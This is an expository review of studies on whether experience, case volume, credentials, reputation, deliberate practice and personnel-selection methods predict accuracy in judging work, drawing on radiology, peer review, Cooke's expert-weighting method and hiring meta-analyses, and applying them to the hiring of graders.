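Even if practice explains the link between volume and accuracy, most of the differences between individual radiologists have other causes. Buist and colleagues reported this for the American radiologists, and the English study found very large variation between readers as well as an overall trend. An employer who picked the busiest readers would raise average accuracy a little but still hire some poor readers.

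An employer may learn more from a direct test, though the evidence is mixed. *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* compared 41 readers' cancer detection in the clinic before and after they took a test. Sensitivity on the test correlated 0.69 with the change in detection, while years of reading mammograms correlated only 0.37. But specificity on the test correlated −0.53 with that change. The readers who later found more cancers may therefore have been the ones who flagged cases more freely, so a rise in detection alone doesn't establish that they became more accurate.

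### What volume supplies

How much a radiologist can learn from a year of practice depends on the cases read that year. With four cancers per 1,000 women, someone who reads 480 mammograms a year sees about two cancers, and someone who reads 5,000 sees about twenty. Normal images and false alarms are far more common. Rosenberg and Seidenwurm suggest that reviewing recalled cases mainly teaches radiologists about false positives, because the great majority of follow-up tests find no cancer. That would explain why higher volume often goes with fewer false alarms but seldom with more cancers found. Reed's team similarly found that differences in readers' scores had more to do with specificity than with locating cancers.

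The type of case matters as well. In the 2011 American study, cancer detection was highest among radiologists for whom at least one in five mammograms was diagnostic. If this carries over to grading, a developer should ask an applicant how many similar pieces of work they judged in the past year, how many of those were seriously flawed, and how often they learned they had been wrong. An applicant who has approved 5,000 reports but never heard what became of them has had little chance to learn from that experience.

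High volume also makes it possible to measure how well a radiologist performs. *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance* calculates that a radiologist must read about 2,770 screening mammograms in a year before anyone can confidently call their performance adequate. The average American radiologist reads 1,777. In the practice studied, a year's data was enough to judge recall rates but included too few cancers to judge cancer detection. Rosenberg and Seidenwurm propose adding mammograms with known cancers to routine screening, so that even low-volume radiologists would see enough cancers to learn from and the programme would have enough to score their performance.

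## Whether titles and reputation predict performance on tests with known answers

Researchers can check radiologists' readings against cancer registries, but they seldom have a similar record for judgments of written work. They therefore have to supply the right answers themselves, by planting errors in a paper or by asking people to predict results that are not yet public. They can then check whether professors, board-certified doctors or people whom colleagues admire are right more often than others in the same field.

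### Who writes good peer reviews

Peer review, in which scientists assess a paper before a journal publishes it, is probably the established job most similar to grading long technical answers. At *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, editors score every review from 1 to 5, and 3 counts as satisfactory. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared these scores with what 306 reviewers reported about their training and careers. Most of the reviewers were associate or full professors, and together they had written 2,856 reviews in four years.

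Callaham and Tercier found that academic rank, training in critical appraisal (judging a study's methods) and having led a research grant did not predict whether a reviewer would write a good review. Reviewers at university-run hospitals had 1.85 times the odds of writing an acceptable review, and those who had assessed grant applications had 1.89 times the odds. Members of research ethics boards did worse, which Callaham and Tercier couldn't explain. All the reviewer characteristics together gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.52, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

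Editors' scores are opinions, so they measure review quality imperfectly. But if titles had swayed the editors, rank would have looked more useful than it was, and it still didn't predict quality. Range restriction is a more serious worry, because the journal had already dropped its worst reviewers and only 7 per cent of the reviews were unsatisfactory. The same survey might predict quality better among first-time applicants.

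Callaham and Tercier found only four earlier studies of the question. In one, reviewers with high rank and a reputation as leaders produced the lowest share of good reviews and refused the most invitations. In another, at the *BMJ*, only youth and training in statistics or epidemiology predicted quality, and they explained 2 per cent of the variation. In a third, reviewers who were under 40, came from a top institution, knew the editor and didn't know who had written the paper had an 87 per cent chance of producing a good review, compared with 7 per cent for reviewers with none of these characteristics. Only 4 per cent of reviewers had all four, and a CV wouldn't show whether a reviewer knew the editor or knew who had written the paper.

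Editors who can't predict good reviewing from a CV tend to go back to people whose past reviews were good. García-Doval (2007), in *Training and Experience of Peer Reviewers*, pointed out that this works only if reviewers perform consistently from one paper to the next. Callaham and Tercier had not reported whether they do. An employer who relies on a trial task also assumes that people who do well on one task will do well on others.

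### Planted errors and overstated conclusions

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent three papers to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a leading medical journal, after inserting nine major and five minor errors of method into each paper. On average, reviewers reported 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30 per cent. Short training courses helped only slightly, and a Cochrane review of ten studies also concluded that such training may slightly improve error detection.

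Reviewers differed widely around the average. *Keep calm and carry on* reports a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper. If all reviewers had been equally good at spotting each error, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of at most about 1.4. Some reviewers were therefore better than others, or at least worked harder on that paper, and an employer could try to select for that difference.

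Unlike a count of planted errors, a trial in Japan measured false alarms as well as missed errors. In *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts*, Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues (2019) gave each of 567 primary care doctors one abstract, the summary at the start of a research paper. About half of the doctors received an abstract whose conclusion claimed more than the results supported. Doctors rated the conclusion's validity from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted a rating below 5 as correct for an overstated abstract and 5 or more as correct for a sound one.

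| | Marked down the overstated abstract | Accepted the sound abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Had led clinical research | 67% (71 of 106) | 50% (47 of 94) |
| Had not | 49% (88 of 180) | 60% (112 of 187) |

Doctors who had led research caught more overstatement but also marked down more sound work. Much of this difference seems to reflect a lower threshold for finding fault, the same kind of shift that complicated the mammography studies. On the same assumptions as before, *d′* is 0.44 for the doctors with research experience and 0.22 for the others, but with this many doctors, chance could easily produce that gap. Both figures are very low (the Norwegian radiologists scored about 3), although half the doctors spent less than three minutes on the task.

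Doctors with a doctorate were not detectably better at catching overstatement, and neither were board-certified doctors, though only 27 of the 286 doctors who read an overstated abstract lacked certification. The odds of catching an overstatement fell by about a third with each decade since graduation. Time since graduation made no difference to how doctors rated sound abstracts, so stricter rating overall can't explain recent graduates' better results. Tsujimoto and colleagues suggest that younger doctors benefited from Japanese medical schools' newer teaching on how to appraise evidence. Only about one in nine invited doctors responded, and those who did were probably keener readers of research than most doctors.

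### Standing among colleagues

The life scientists in Burgman and colleagues' workshops largely agreed on who would do best on a test of five to ten factual questions from their field. People's self-ratings correlated with their colleagues' ratings of them at between 0.68 and 0.94. They agreed even when most participants were strangers who had heard only a one-minute introduction from each person. In every workshop, people with more years of experience got higher ratings.

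The ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. Across the six workshops, the correlation between ratings and accuracy ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 before the participants discussed the questions, and from −0.12 to 0.47 afterwards. A positive correlation means that better-regarded people came closer to the truth. None of the correlations was statistically significant.

This does not show that reputation is worthless. In a workshop of 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant, and a handful of questions is a poor measure of anyone's accuracy. Averaged over the six workshops, weighted by size, the correlation between reputation and accuracy is about +0.18 both before and after discussion. An employer relying on a link that weak would still be wrong about most individuals. Burgman and colleagues note that every group had at least one person who was consistently quite accurate,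 and conclude that "the only way to identify them is to test participants."

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports how 76 experts on the Great Barrier Reef answered factual questions. Those with the title of doctor or professor were no more accurate than the rest, and age and type of employer made no clear difference either. But the 54 who had published at least one paper or technical report judged their own uncertainty better than the 22 who hadn't.

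### Cooke's method

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, developed a way to use such tests when a decision depends on the opinions of several experts. Each expert answers the questions that matter for the decision, which nobody can yet settle. They also answer about ten calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. Each answer consists of a median and a range that should contain the true value nine times in ten. The organisers then give more weight to the experts who did better on the calibration questions.

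An expert who gives ten ranges, each meant to have a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value, should expect about one true value to fall outside. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, calculate that an expert whose ranges are honest and accurate would see three or more fall outside only 7 per cent of the time. The chance drops to 1 per cent for four or more and 0.2 per cent for five or more.

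The full score also uses the median, so each true value lands in one of four bins, which should receive 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the values. If *s* is the share that actually landed in a bin, *p* the share that should have, and *N* the number of questions, the mismatch is

T = 2N · Σ s·ln(s/p)

summed over the four bins. The expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large, using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Here are two imaginary experts with ten questions each:

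| | Below the range | Range, lower part | Range, upper part | Above the range | T | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.68 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

Expert B's ranges are much too narrow. Narrow ranges are useful when they contain the true value, so Cooke multiplies the calibration score by an informativeness score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Informativeness usually varies only about threefold within a panel. Even if B's informativeness score were three times A's, A would get more than a hundred times B's weight. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight.

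Nine specialists on the Great Lakes took a test with known answers for a study of invasive species. Their calibration scores ran from 0.45 down to about two billionths, and only two of them received any weight when their forecasts were combined. The expert who gave the narrowest ranges had the worst calibration. All nine had strong professional qualifications, which is typical of these panels. In 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed, 233 of 320 established experts scored 0.05 or less. Colson and Cooke also describe an attempt to weight experts by how often other scientists cited them. This weighting could give the combined forecasts "unacceptably low" accuracy.

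### Do the weights hold up on new questions?

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that Cooke's weights did better than equal weights in 44 of 45 studies in an early comparison. But it criticizes that comparison for using the same questions and scoring formula that had set the weights.

A fairer test sets the experts' weights using some calibration questions and scores the weighted panel on others. Clemen (2008) raised this issue in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, and his tests favoured Cooke's weights in only 9 of 14 studies. In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) split the questions in half instead, and his weights won 20 of 26 comparisons. He argued that Clemen's method, which removed one question at a time, was biased against his weights. Removing a question raises the weight of whoever answered it badly, and the reweighted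 panel is then scored on that same question.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, later used about 80 per cent of the questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. Performance weights scored better than equal weights in 42 of 49 studies. Their advantage came from narrower ranges, as their average calibration on the new questions was slightly worse (0.43 compared with 0.54). Someone who cares more about avoiding overconfidence than about precision might reasonably prefer equal weights.

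The benefit probably depends on how bad a panel's worst members are. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weighting to panels of language models. Equal weights were competitive when all the models were strong, but became fragile when unreliable ones were included.

Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were just noise. They shuffled each panel's answers a thousand times to create imaginary experts, each with answers from several real people. If the differences were noise, the real panel's average calibration should have ranked in the top 5 per cent of shuffles in two or three of the 49 studies. It ranked that high in 20. This partly answers García-Doval, because it means that a person's performance on some questions helps predict their performance on others. However, the test covers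 only questions answered at about the same time, and only skill at judging one's own uncertainty.

Other critics think the tests are too short. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's argument that ten questions can't establish whether someone is well calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two people would take 1,546 judgments. On a ten-question test, an expert whose "90 per cent" ranges contain the truth only 80 per cent of the time has about a 38 per cent chance of missing at most one question and so appearing well calibrated. A short test can expose Expert B, but it can't rank several good experts. In *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015), Bolger and Rowe insist that only experiments will settle whether weighting experts unequally is worthwhile.

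Related questions make the problem worse. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) covers questions that share a cause, such as those about the same economic indicator in several regions. One surprise can push many true values outside an expert's ranges at once. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should fail 5 per cent of well-calibrated experts failed up to 68 per cent of them. In three real studies, 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones. Some of the 233 experts with low scores may therefore have been unlucky. A developer who tests graders on ten answers to similar prompts from the same model should also expect to learn less than they would from ten unrelated answers.

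### Examination scores and patients' deaths

Some credentials rest on a test with known answers. American doctors who finish training in internal medicine can take a certification examination set by the American Board of Internal Medicine. During training, their supervisors also rate them on "milestones", which include medical knowledge. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) compared both measures with hospital patients' outcomes. The study followed 6,898 newly trained hospitalists through 455,120 admissions, comparing doctors within the same hospital and adjusting for differences between patients.

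Patients whose doctors had scored in the top quarter on the examination were 8.0 per cent less likely to die within seven days than patients whose doctors had scored in the bottom quarter, and 9.3 per cent less likely to return to hospital in that time. Since 3.5 per cent of all patients died within seven days, the difference was about three deaths per 1,000 admissions. Over 30 days, the top scorers' patients were only 3.5 per cent less likely to die, and scores were not linked to readmissions.

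Supervisors' ratings predicted none of these outcomes. Patients of highly rated doctors died at a rate 2.7 per cent higher than patients of low-rated doctors, with a margin of error from 5.2 per cent lower to 10.6 per cent higher. That range includes zero, but it excludes a reduction in the death rate as large as the one estimated for the examination. The rating for medical knowledge predicted the outcomes no better, although ABIM's *Certification exam scores for new doctors are associated with fewer deaths* states that the rating's designers meant it to measure the same thing as the examination.

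ABIM has an interest in showing that its examinations matter, and Gray works there. Doctors with high scores may also differ from their colleagues in ways that the adjustments missed. A later study of more than 4,000 hospitalists found a similar gap, with 4.1 fewer deaths per 1,000 admissions for the top-scoring quarter than for the bottom quarter (ABIM, 2025). These doctors took ABIM's continuing test, which is open-book and answered a few questions at a time. But their patients were treated in the two years before the scores, so the study shows that knowledge and results are associated, but not that scores predict later results.

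Supervisors do notice some qualities that matter to patients. In *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice*, their ratings of trainees' professionalism and communication were associated with how patients rated the same doctors a year or so later. A supervisor can watch a trainee talk to patients, but may have trouble telling whether a confident diagnosis rests on sound knowledge. A former manager's reference for a grading job could likewise be more informative about professionalism and communication than about knowledge.

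### What a pass leaves out

A licence or certificate usually shows only that someone passed. Suppose examination scores follow a bell curve, correlate 0.30 with later accuracy, and 90 per cent of candidates pass. The correlation between passing and later accuracy is then only about 0.18. The licence can't help an employer choose among people who all passed, though their scores can. A title such as "professor" usually provides even less information about accuracy, because it also depends on publications, funding and how long someone has stayed in the job.

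A basic qualification is still useful for screening out the least expert people. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* describes an experiment in which teachers at a technical college were better calibrated and more informative on technical questions than their students. Colson and Cooke add that experts lose this advantage on general knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, and that scores on such questions don't predict performance in the expert's own field. A developer who wants chemistry answers graded therefore has good reason to require a chemistry qualification, but little reason to prefer full professors among those who have one. If an applicant has taken a relevant exam, the developer could ask for the mark.

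## Studies of deliberate practice and accumulated experience

The psychologist Anders Ericsson believed that how people train matters far more than how long they have been in a field. In *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Romer (1993) argued that people reach the highest levels through *deliberate practice*, which differs from simply doing the job because it is designed to improve a specific weakness, with feedback and repetition. If they were right, years of work are mostly the wrong thing for an employer to count.

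### Why ordinary work stops teaching

In a three-hour baseball game, a batter may face 5 to 15 pitches, of which one or two test a particular weakness. In three hours of practice with a pitcher, the same batter gets several hundred attempts and can use them all to work on that weakness. People working to a deadline also stick to the method they know, because a new one might fail.

Ericsson (2006), in *The Influence of Experience and Deliberate Practice*, explained why performance levels off. Beginners concentrate on each step and try to avoid gross mistakes. With experience these mistakes become rare, and people can do the task acceptably with little effort, often after less than 50 hours for driving or typing. By then the skill has become automatic and is hard to adjust, so it stops improving. Future experts resist this by working towards things they can't yet do. They also build a more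 detailed idea of what good performance is like, which lets them notice when they fall short.

On this account, a grader might learn within months to recognise at a glance an answer that looks good, then keep grading that way for twenty years.

People whose performance has plateaued may still be able to improve. Ericsson and colleagues describe typesetters with about ten years' experience who improved by 58 to 97 per cent over 20 weeks after a bonus scheme began to reward better performance. But a bonus also makes people try harder, so it isn't clear how much of the gain was learning.

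### The Berlin violinists

Ericsson and colleagues tested their theory on 30 violin students at a music academy in West Berlin. Professors named students who might become international soloists, and ten of them took part as the "best" group. The researchers matched them by age and sex with ten "good" students from the same department and ten from the music education department, which had lower entry standards.

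Each student estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone in every year since taking up the violin. By age 18, the best group had practised for an average of 7,410 hours, the good group for 5,301 and the future music teachers for 3,420.

The students also kept a diary for one week, accounting for each day in 15-minute blocks. The best and good groups both averaged about 24 hours of practice alone that week, while the future teachers averaged about nine. The evidence that the best violinists had practised more than the good ones therefore comes entirely from the students' recollections.

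Ericsson and colleagues could check the students' estimates only for current practice. Estimates for a typical week correlated 0.74 with the students' diaries but were 5.2 hours too high on average, apparently because students gave the amount they aimed for. Averaged over ten years, the gap between the best and good groups is about four hours a week, which is smaller than that error. All three groups overestimated by similar amounts, which is reassuring, but it doesn't show how well 23-year-olds remember how much they practised at twelve. The groups must also have overlapped a good deal, because the published results imply a standard deviation of about 2,200 hours within each group, slightly more than the gap between the best and the good.

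Even perfect records of practice would not show whether practice caused the improvement, because a child who improves quickly may enjoy practising more and get better teachers. In *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020) cite a large twin study that attributed about half of the variation in how much people practised music to genetic differences.

Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated the study with 39 violinists in Cleveland. This time the interviewers didn't know which group a student was in, and the students didn't know that there were groups. By 18, the best violinists had practised alone for 8,224 hours, the good ones for 9,844 and the less accomplished ones for 4,558. Contrary to the theory, the good violinists had practised more than the best, though the difference was small enough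 to be due to chance. The less accomplished group had clearly practised less than the good one, as in Berlin.

Macnamara and Maitra calculated that practice explained 26 per cent of the variation in performance across their three Cleveland groups. On the same basis, the results printed in 1993 imply about 38 per cent for Berlin. The 48 per cent they gave for Berlin was calculated differently and overstates the contrast. The margin of error for Cleveland runs from 3 to 44 per cent, so the two studies' results may be consistent on the overall size of the effect. They differ on whether practice separates the best from the good, which would matter to an employer looking for elite graders. The Cleveland students had also entered many more competitions, and practice may explain less of the variation among people who are already very advanced.

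### How much practice explains in different fields

Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, pooled 157 results from 88 studies with 11,135 participants. They reported the share of variance in performance that practice explained, which is the square of the correlation between the two. They revised the figures slightly in a 2018 *Corrigendum*:

| Field | Share explained, as first published | Share explained, corrected |
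|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 24% |
| Music | 21% | 23% |
| Sport | 18% | 20% |
| Education | 4% | 5% |
| Professions | under 1% | 1% |

A useful predictor can look weak when its strength is reported as a share of variance. The corrected figure for games corresponds to a correlation of about 0.49. If practice and performance both follow bell curves, the person with more practice will be the better player in about 66 per cent of random pairs. For the professions, the same calculation gives about 53 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

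The figure for professions comes from seven results covering 321 programmers, military pilots, football referees and insurance sellers. The average correlation was 0.05, and its reported significance level implies an error range of about −0.15 to 0.25. This is too little evidence to conclude that practice makes no difference in professional work. Referees do make judgments, but none of these jobs is much like grading long documents.

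Practice explained 24 per cent of the variance in performance in highly predictable activities, such as running, but only 4 per cent in unpredictable ones, such as handling an aviation emergency. This fits the theory that people learn most where cues reliably predict outcomes.

The results also depended on how researchers measured hours of practice. Practice explained 20 per cent of the variance in performance when researchers interviewed people about their past, 12 per cent when they used a questionnaire and 5 per cent when someone had logged the hours at the time. People who know they are good may remember having worked harder than they did. Another possibility is that logs are more common in studies of a single university course, where practice explains little regardless of how it is measured.

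### Ericsson's reply

Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, objected that most of the pooled studies had not measured deliberate practice. They define it as practice in which a qualified teacher works with one trainee, sets a goal the trainee can picture, and prescribes an exercise that gives immediate feedback and allows repeated attempts. The pooled studies had counted nursing students' hours at lectures and footballers' team training. One study also counted hours spent watching the sport on television. In that study, international athletes had eight times as many hours of individual coaching as state-level athletes, who watched nearly twice as much television coverage of the sport. Adding coaching and viewing hours together would hide a real effect of coaching, so the objection has some merit.

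Ericsson and Harwell kept 14 of the 88 studies. In these, practice had an average correlation of 0.54 with performance, which is 29 per cent of the variance. They then corrected for measurement error by dividing the correlation by the square root of the two measures' reliabilities multiplied together. With reliabilities of 0.6 for practice and 0.8 for performance, this gives

0.54 / √(0.6 × 0.8) = 0.78

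and the share rises to 61 per cent. With 0.8 for both, it would be 46 per cent. Ericsson had earlier put the reliability of practice estimates at 0.7 to 0.8. There is a fair argument for the lower figure, since people probably remember distant years less well than recent ones. But a recruiter only ever has the imperfect estimate, so the uncorrected 29 per cent is the more relevant number.

Changing the definition also excludes evidence that had supported the theory, as Hambrick and colleagues explain. In an earlier commentary, Ericsson had rejected 87 of the 88 studies, often because they had no record of a teacher supervising most of the practice. The rejected studies included his own work on darts players and spelling contestants, which he had previously cited as support for the theory. The Berlin study is also doubtful by that standard, because the researchers asked about solitary practice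 but not whether a teacher had designed it.

A theory with a narrow definition can still be refuted, and its predictions can be more precise. If a teacher's design is what matters, hours of teacher-designed practice should predict performance better than hours of self-directed practice. Among Ericsson and Harwell's 14 studies, the correlations were 0.56 for practice with a teacher and 0.51 for practice without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the Cleveland study, teacher-designed practice explained 23 per cent of the variance and all solitary practice explained 26 per cent. The more precise prediction therefore has little support so far. The theory becomes hard to refute when its defenders decide which studies count after seeing the results, and Ericsson's changing criteria left him open to the charge of doing this.

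The narrow version of deliberate practice would also be of little use in hiring graders, because hardly any working chemists or lawyers have weekly lessons with a teacher who sets exercises in judging other people's work.

### Improvement, differences between people, and years of work

Participants in the dispute conflate three claims: that practice makes a person better, that it explains why some people are better than others, and that years of work count as practice.

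Practice can improve everyone's performance without explaining why some people perform better than others. Suppose one grader starts with 60 per cent of verdicts right and reaches 75 per cent after 200 practice cases, while another starts at 80 per cent and reaches 90 per cent after 50 cases. Both improved, but the one with less practice is the better grader. Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald left training experiments out of their analysis, so their low figure for the professions is not evidence that training professionals is pointless.

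The evidence that practice causes improvement is strong when the task is clear and people see their results. In one experiment, more than 200 hours of training raised the number of random digits a student could recall from 7 to 79. Another participant, who only rehearsed the digits, hardly improved. Those who did improve made the digits memorable by linking them to things they already knew.

Judgment can be drilled with a bank of X-rays or electrocardiograms (traces of the heart's electrical activity). The learner commits to a diagnosis, sees the confirmed answer at once and moves on to the next case. A few hours of this can include more examples of a rare disorder than years on a ward. The test afterwards has to use new cases, because the learner may only have memorised the old ones. It also has to count false alarms, because feedback may only make people more likely to flag cases, as it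 did with radiologists who practised on test mammograms. Judging long written answers is harder to drill, because someone must first establish what is wrong with each one.

There is moderate evidence that practice explains differences in skill between people in games, music and sport. Practice and skill are clearly correlated in these fields, but researchers disagree about the cause. There is too little evidence from the professions to say much about them.

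The claim that years of work count as practice has the weakest support. Ericsson and Harwell class doing one's job as "naïve practice". They describe older professional pianists who had practised alone for an average of 57,739 hours but played no better on test tasks than young experts who had averaged 17,927. Age may have cancelled some of the benefit. But the older pianists' practice over the previous ten years predicted their performance better than their lifetime total did, which suggests that much of their later practice only maintained their skill. Ericsson also cites research in which physics professors at Berkeley were not consistently better than students at introductory problems. Such problems test only a narrow part of a professor's expertise, but they are close to the work some graders do.

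Insurance sellers seem to be an exception. Their sales correlated 0.37 with the number of cases they handled, but only 0.21 with current deliberate practice and 0.13 with accumulated deliberate practice. As with surgeons, though, skill may be part of the reason some sellers handle more cases.

### The first few hundred cases

Beginners do seem to learn from work. In *Quality of care associated with number of cases seen*, Japanese trainees who were on average less than two years out of medical school improved their scores over their first 100 to 200 cases and then levelled off. Trainees with more years since graduation also scored higher, but that link disappeared once the researchers controlled for the number of cases. For these trainees at least, an employer who knew the number of cases would have had little reason to consider years since graduation as well.

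The researchers compared different trainees on a single day instead of following the same trainees over time. The trainees estimated their own case counts, which ranged from 10 to 11,400. More capable or more motivated trainees may have seen more patients. The researchers also scored the written answers against lists of recommended care, so scores may have levelled off partly because the test could not measure the finer skills that come later.

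When the total number of cases was the same, seeing more patients with the tested diseases made no detectable difference. The researchers suggest that trainees were learning general skills they could apply to any patient, such as taking a history and choosing diagnostic tests. This is more transfer than most research on expertise would predict, but it occurred within one specialty and among beginners.

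Average scores also differed by eight points between university-affiliated and other teaching hospitals, on a scale with a standard deviation of ten. The researchers agreed not to reveal which type did better. One hospital known for its teaching had the second-highest average, although its trainees had seen relatively few patients with the diseases in the test. Good teaching may have made up for the smaller number of cases, or the hospital may have attracted better trainees.

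Mammography readers also improved most early on, but over thousands of images rather than hundreds of patients, so the number of cases needed for training varies by field. A recruiter can still learn more by asking about cases than about years. An applicant who has spent two years checking 300 proposed chemical syntheses, each later attempted in a laboratory, has had 300 chances to compare her judgment with a result, which may be more than someone else gets in fifteen years.

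The recruiter could ask how many similar judgments an applicant has made and which proved wrong, then ask how two or three of the mistakes came to light and what the applicant now checks as a result. Someone who learned from feedback should be able to answer in detail, though a good talker might too. Recent cases deserve more weight than old ones, given the findings on pianists. Because even conscientious music students overstated their practice in a current week by about five hours, the recruiter should ask for records where they exist and treat round numbers from memory as rough.

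## Hiring studies of what predicts job performance

Since the early twentieth century, industrial psychologists have tested how well CVs, interviews and examinations predict job performance. They measure the predictive value of years of experience and schooling on the same scale as that of tests and interviews, so we can estimate how much an employer loses by choosing from CVs.

### How researchers validate a selection method

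Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a knowledge test would help it hire technicians. It gives every applicant the test, hires some of them without looking at the scores, and waits a year. Supervisors then rate the new technicians' work, and a researcher correlates the ratings with the scores. This correlation is the test's predictive validity.

Few employers will ignore scores they have paid for, so most researchers test people who already work for the employer and compare their scores with their current ratings. This is a *concurrent* study, while one that starts with applicants is a *predictive* study. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* that about 80 per cent of studies are concurrent. Concurrent studies are quicker, but employees may try less hard than applicants and have less reason to fake their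 answers.

According to a 1998 review, a typical study had only 40 to 70 employees. If a test's true validity is 0.30, the result of a study that size could easily fall anywhere between 0.05 and 0.55 by chance. Researchers therefore pool many studies.

Researchers also correct for errors in the ratings, since two supervisors who rate the same person often disagree. In one analysis that Sackett and colleagues cite, the reliability of a single supervisor's rating averaged 0.46 for managerial jobs and 0.61 for others. As Ericsson and Harwell did with practice, researchers divide the observed validity by the square root of the reliability, so a validity of 0.25 becomes 0.32 if the reliability is 0.60.

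### The 1998 ranking and its revision

*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarised 85 years of research on 19 selection methods. Work samples, in which applicants do a piece of the actual job, had the highest validity, at 0.54. Tests of general cognitive ability had a validity of 0.51, and because they are cheap and suit any applicant, Schmidt and Hunter treated them as the main method and the rest as supplements. Validity was 0.18 for years of experience and 0.10 for years of education. It was 0.02 for handwriting analysis, which was then popular with French employers.

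Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, went back to the earlier analyses and concluded that researchers had substantially overestimated many of the validities. The last column below gives the value that validity should exceed in nine settings out of ten:

| Method | 1998 | 2022 | Exceeded in 9 of 10 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
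| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Biographical questionnaire | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |
| Years of education | 0.10 | no new figure | |

In a structured interview, the interviewer asks every applicant the same questions, usually based on an analysis of the job, and scores each answer. In an unstructured one, the interviewer asks whatever seems useful and forms an overall impression. A biographical questionnaire covers past activities and includes only questions whose answers correlated with good performance in an earlier sample.

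The cognitive ability test is the only one of the five best methods that isn't tailored to a particular job, and it may rank even lower today. Sackett and colleagues cite an analysis of 113 studies from this century that found a validity of 0.23 for the test. One suggested reason is that the older data came mostly from manufacturing jobs, while employers now count teamwork as a larger part of good performance.

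The revised figures fell for more than one reason. For cognitive ability, the main cause is a disputed statistical correction. That can't explain the fall for work samples and knowledge tests, because Schmidt and Hunter say in their notes that the correction was impossible in those data. Newer studies probably explain most of that fall. The knowledge test figure also rests on little evidence. According to *What Do We Know About Job Knowledge Tests?* (2025), the evidence for such tests came mainly from one very brief analysis published more than 30 years ago.

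### Experience before hiring

In LSE Business Review, the management researcher Chad Van Iddekinge and three co-authors point out that older studies typically measured how long employees had been in their *current* job or organisation. But recruiters have to judge experience that applicants gained elsewhere.

Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues (2019), in *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience*, pooled 81 samples with data on the experience people had before they were hired. This experience correlated 0.06 with job performance, 0.11 with performance in training and 0.00 with whether people left. Counting only experience with similar tasks, jobs or occupations raised the correlation with job performance only to 0.07, the same figure that Sackett's team gives for years of experience. The fall from 0.18 to 0.07 is therefore probably due more to which years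 researchers counted than to any statistical correction.

There were two exceptions, both based on few studies. Earlier experience predicted performance somewhat better when people had just started the job, and experience with particular tasks predicted how well they did in training. Experience might therefore be a slightly better guide for a developer hiring graders for a three-week project than for one hiring for a year.

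Van Iddekinge and his co-authors suggest that the link is weak because a count of years does not show how well someone did the work, and the same job title can mean different work in different organisations. They also cite an analysis in which more than 80 per cent of online job advertisements required or preferred experience.

The benefit of experience also levels off. Schmidt and Hunter describe research on jobs of medium complexity in which performance rose steadily for about five years and then barely changed. Among people with no more than five years in the job, experience correlated 0.33 with supervisors' ratings and 0.47 with scores on a work sample. An employer might reasonably care whether an applicant has one year of closely matching experience or four, but the difference between ten and twenty years probably matters very little.

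### Degrees, grades and past achievements

Schmidt and Hunter's figure of 0.10 for education comes from comparing people who applied for the same job. Applicants for a semi-skilled manual job, for example, might have between 9 and 12 years of schooling. Schooling still matters a great deal for which jobs people can get, but it is a poor way to rank applicants for the same job.

How well someone did in their studies predicts job performance better than how long they studied. In *Making the grade?*, Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues (2024) found an average correlation of 0.21 between academic and job performance. The correlations were in the 0.30s and 0.40s for courses in the person's main subject, or practical courses that assessed behaviour relevant to the later job. Professors' ratings predicted job performance better than grades did, and official records predicted it better than applicants'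 own reports. If every applicant has a chemistry doctorate, their marks in analytical chemistry may still be worth asking for.

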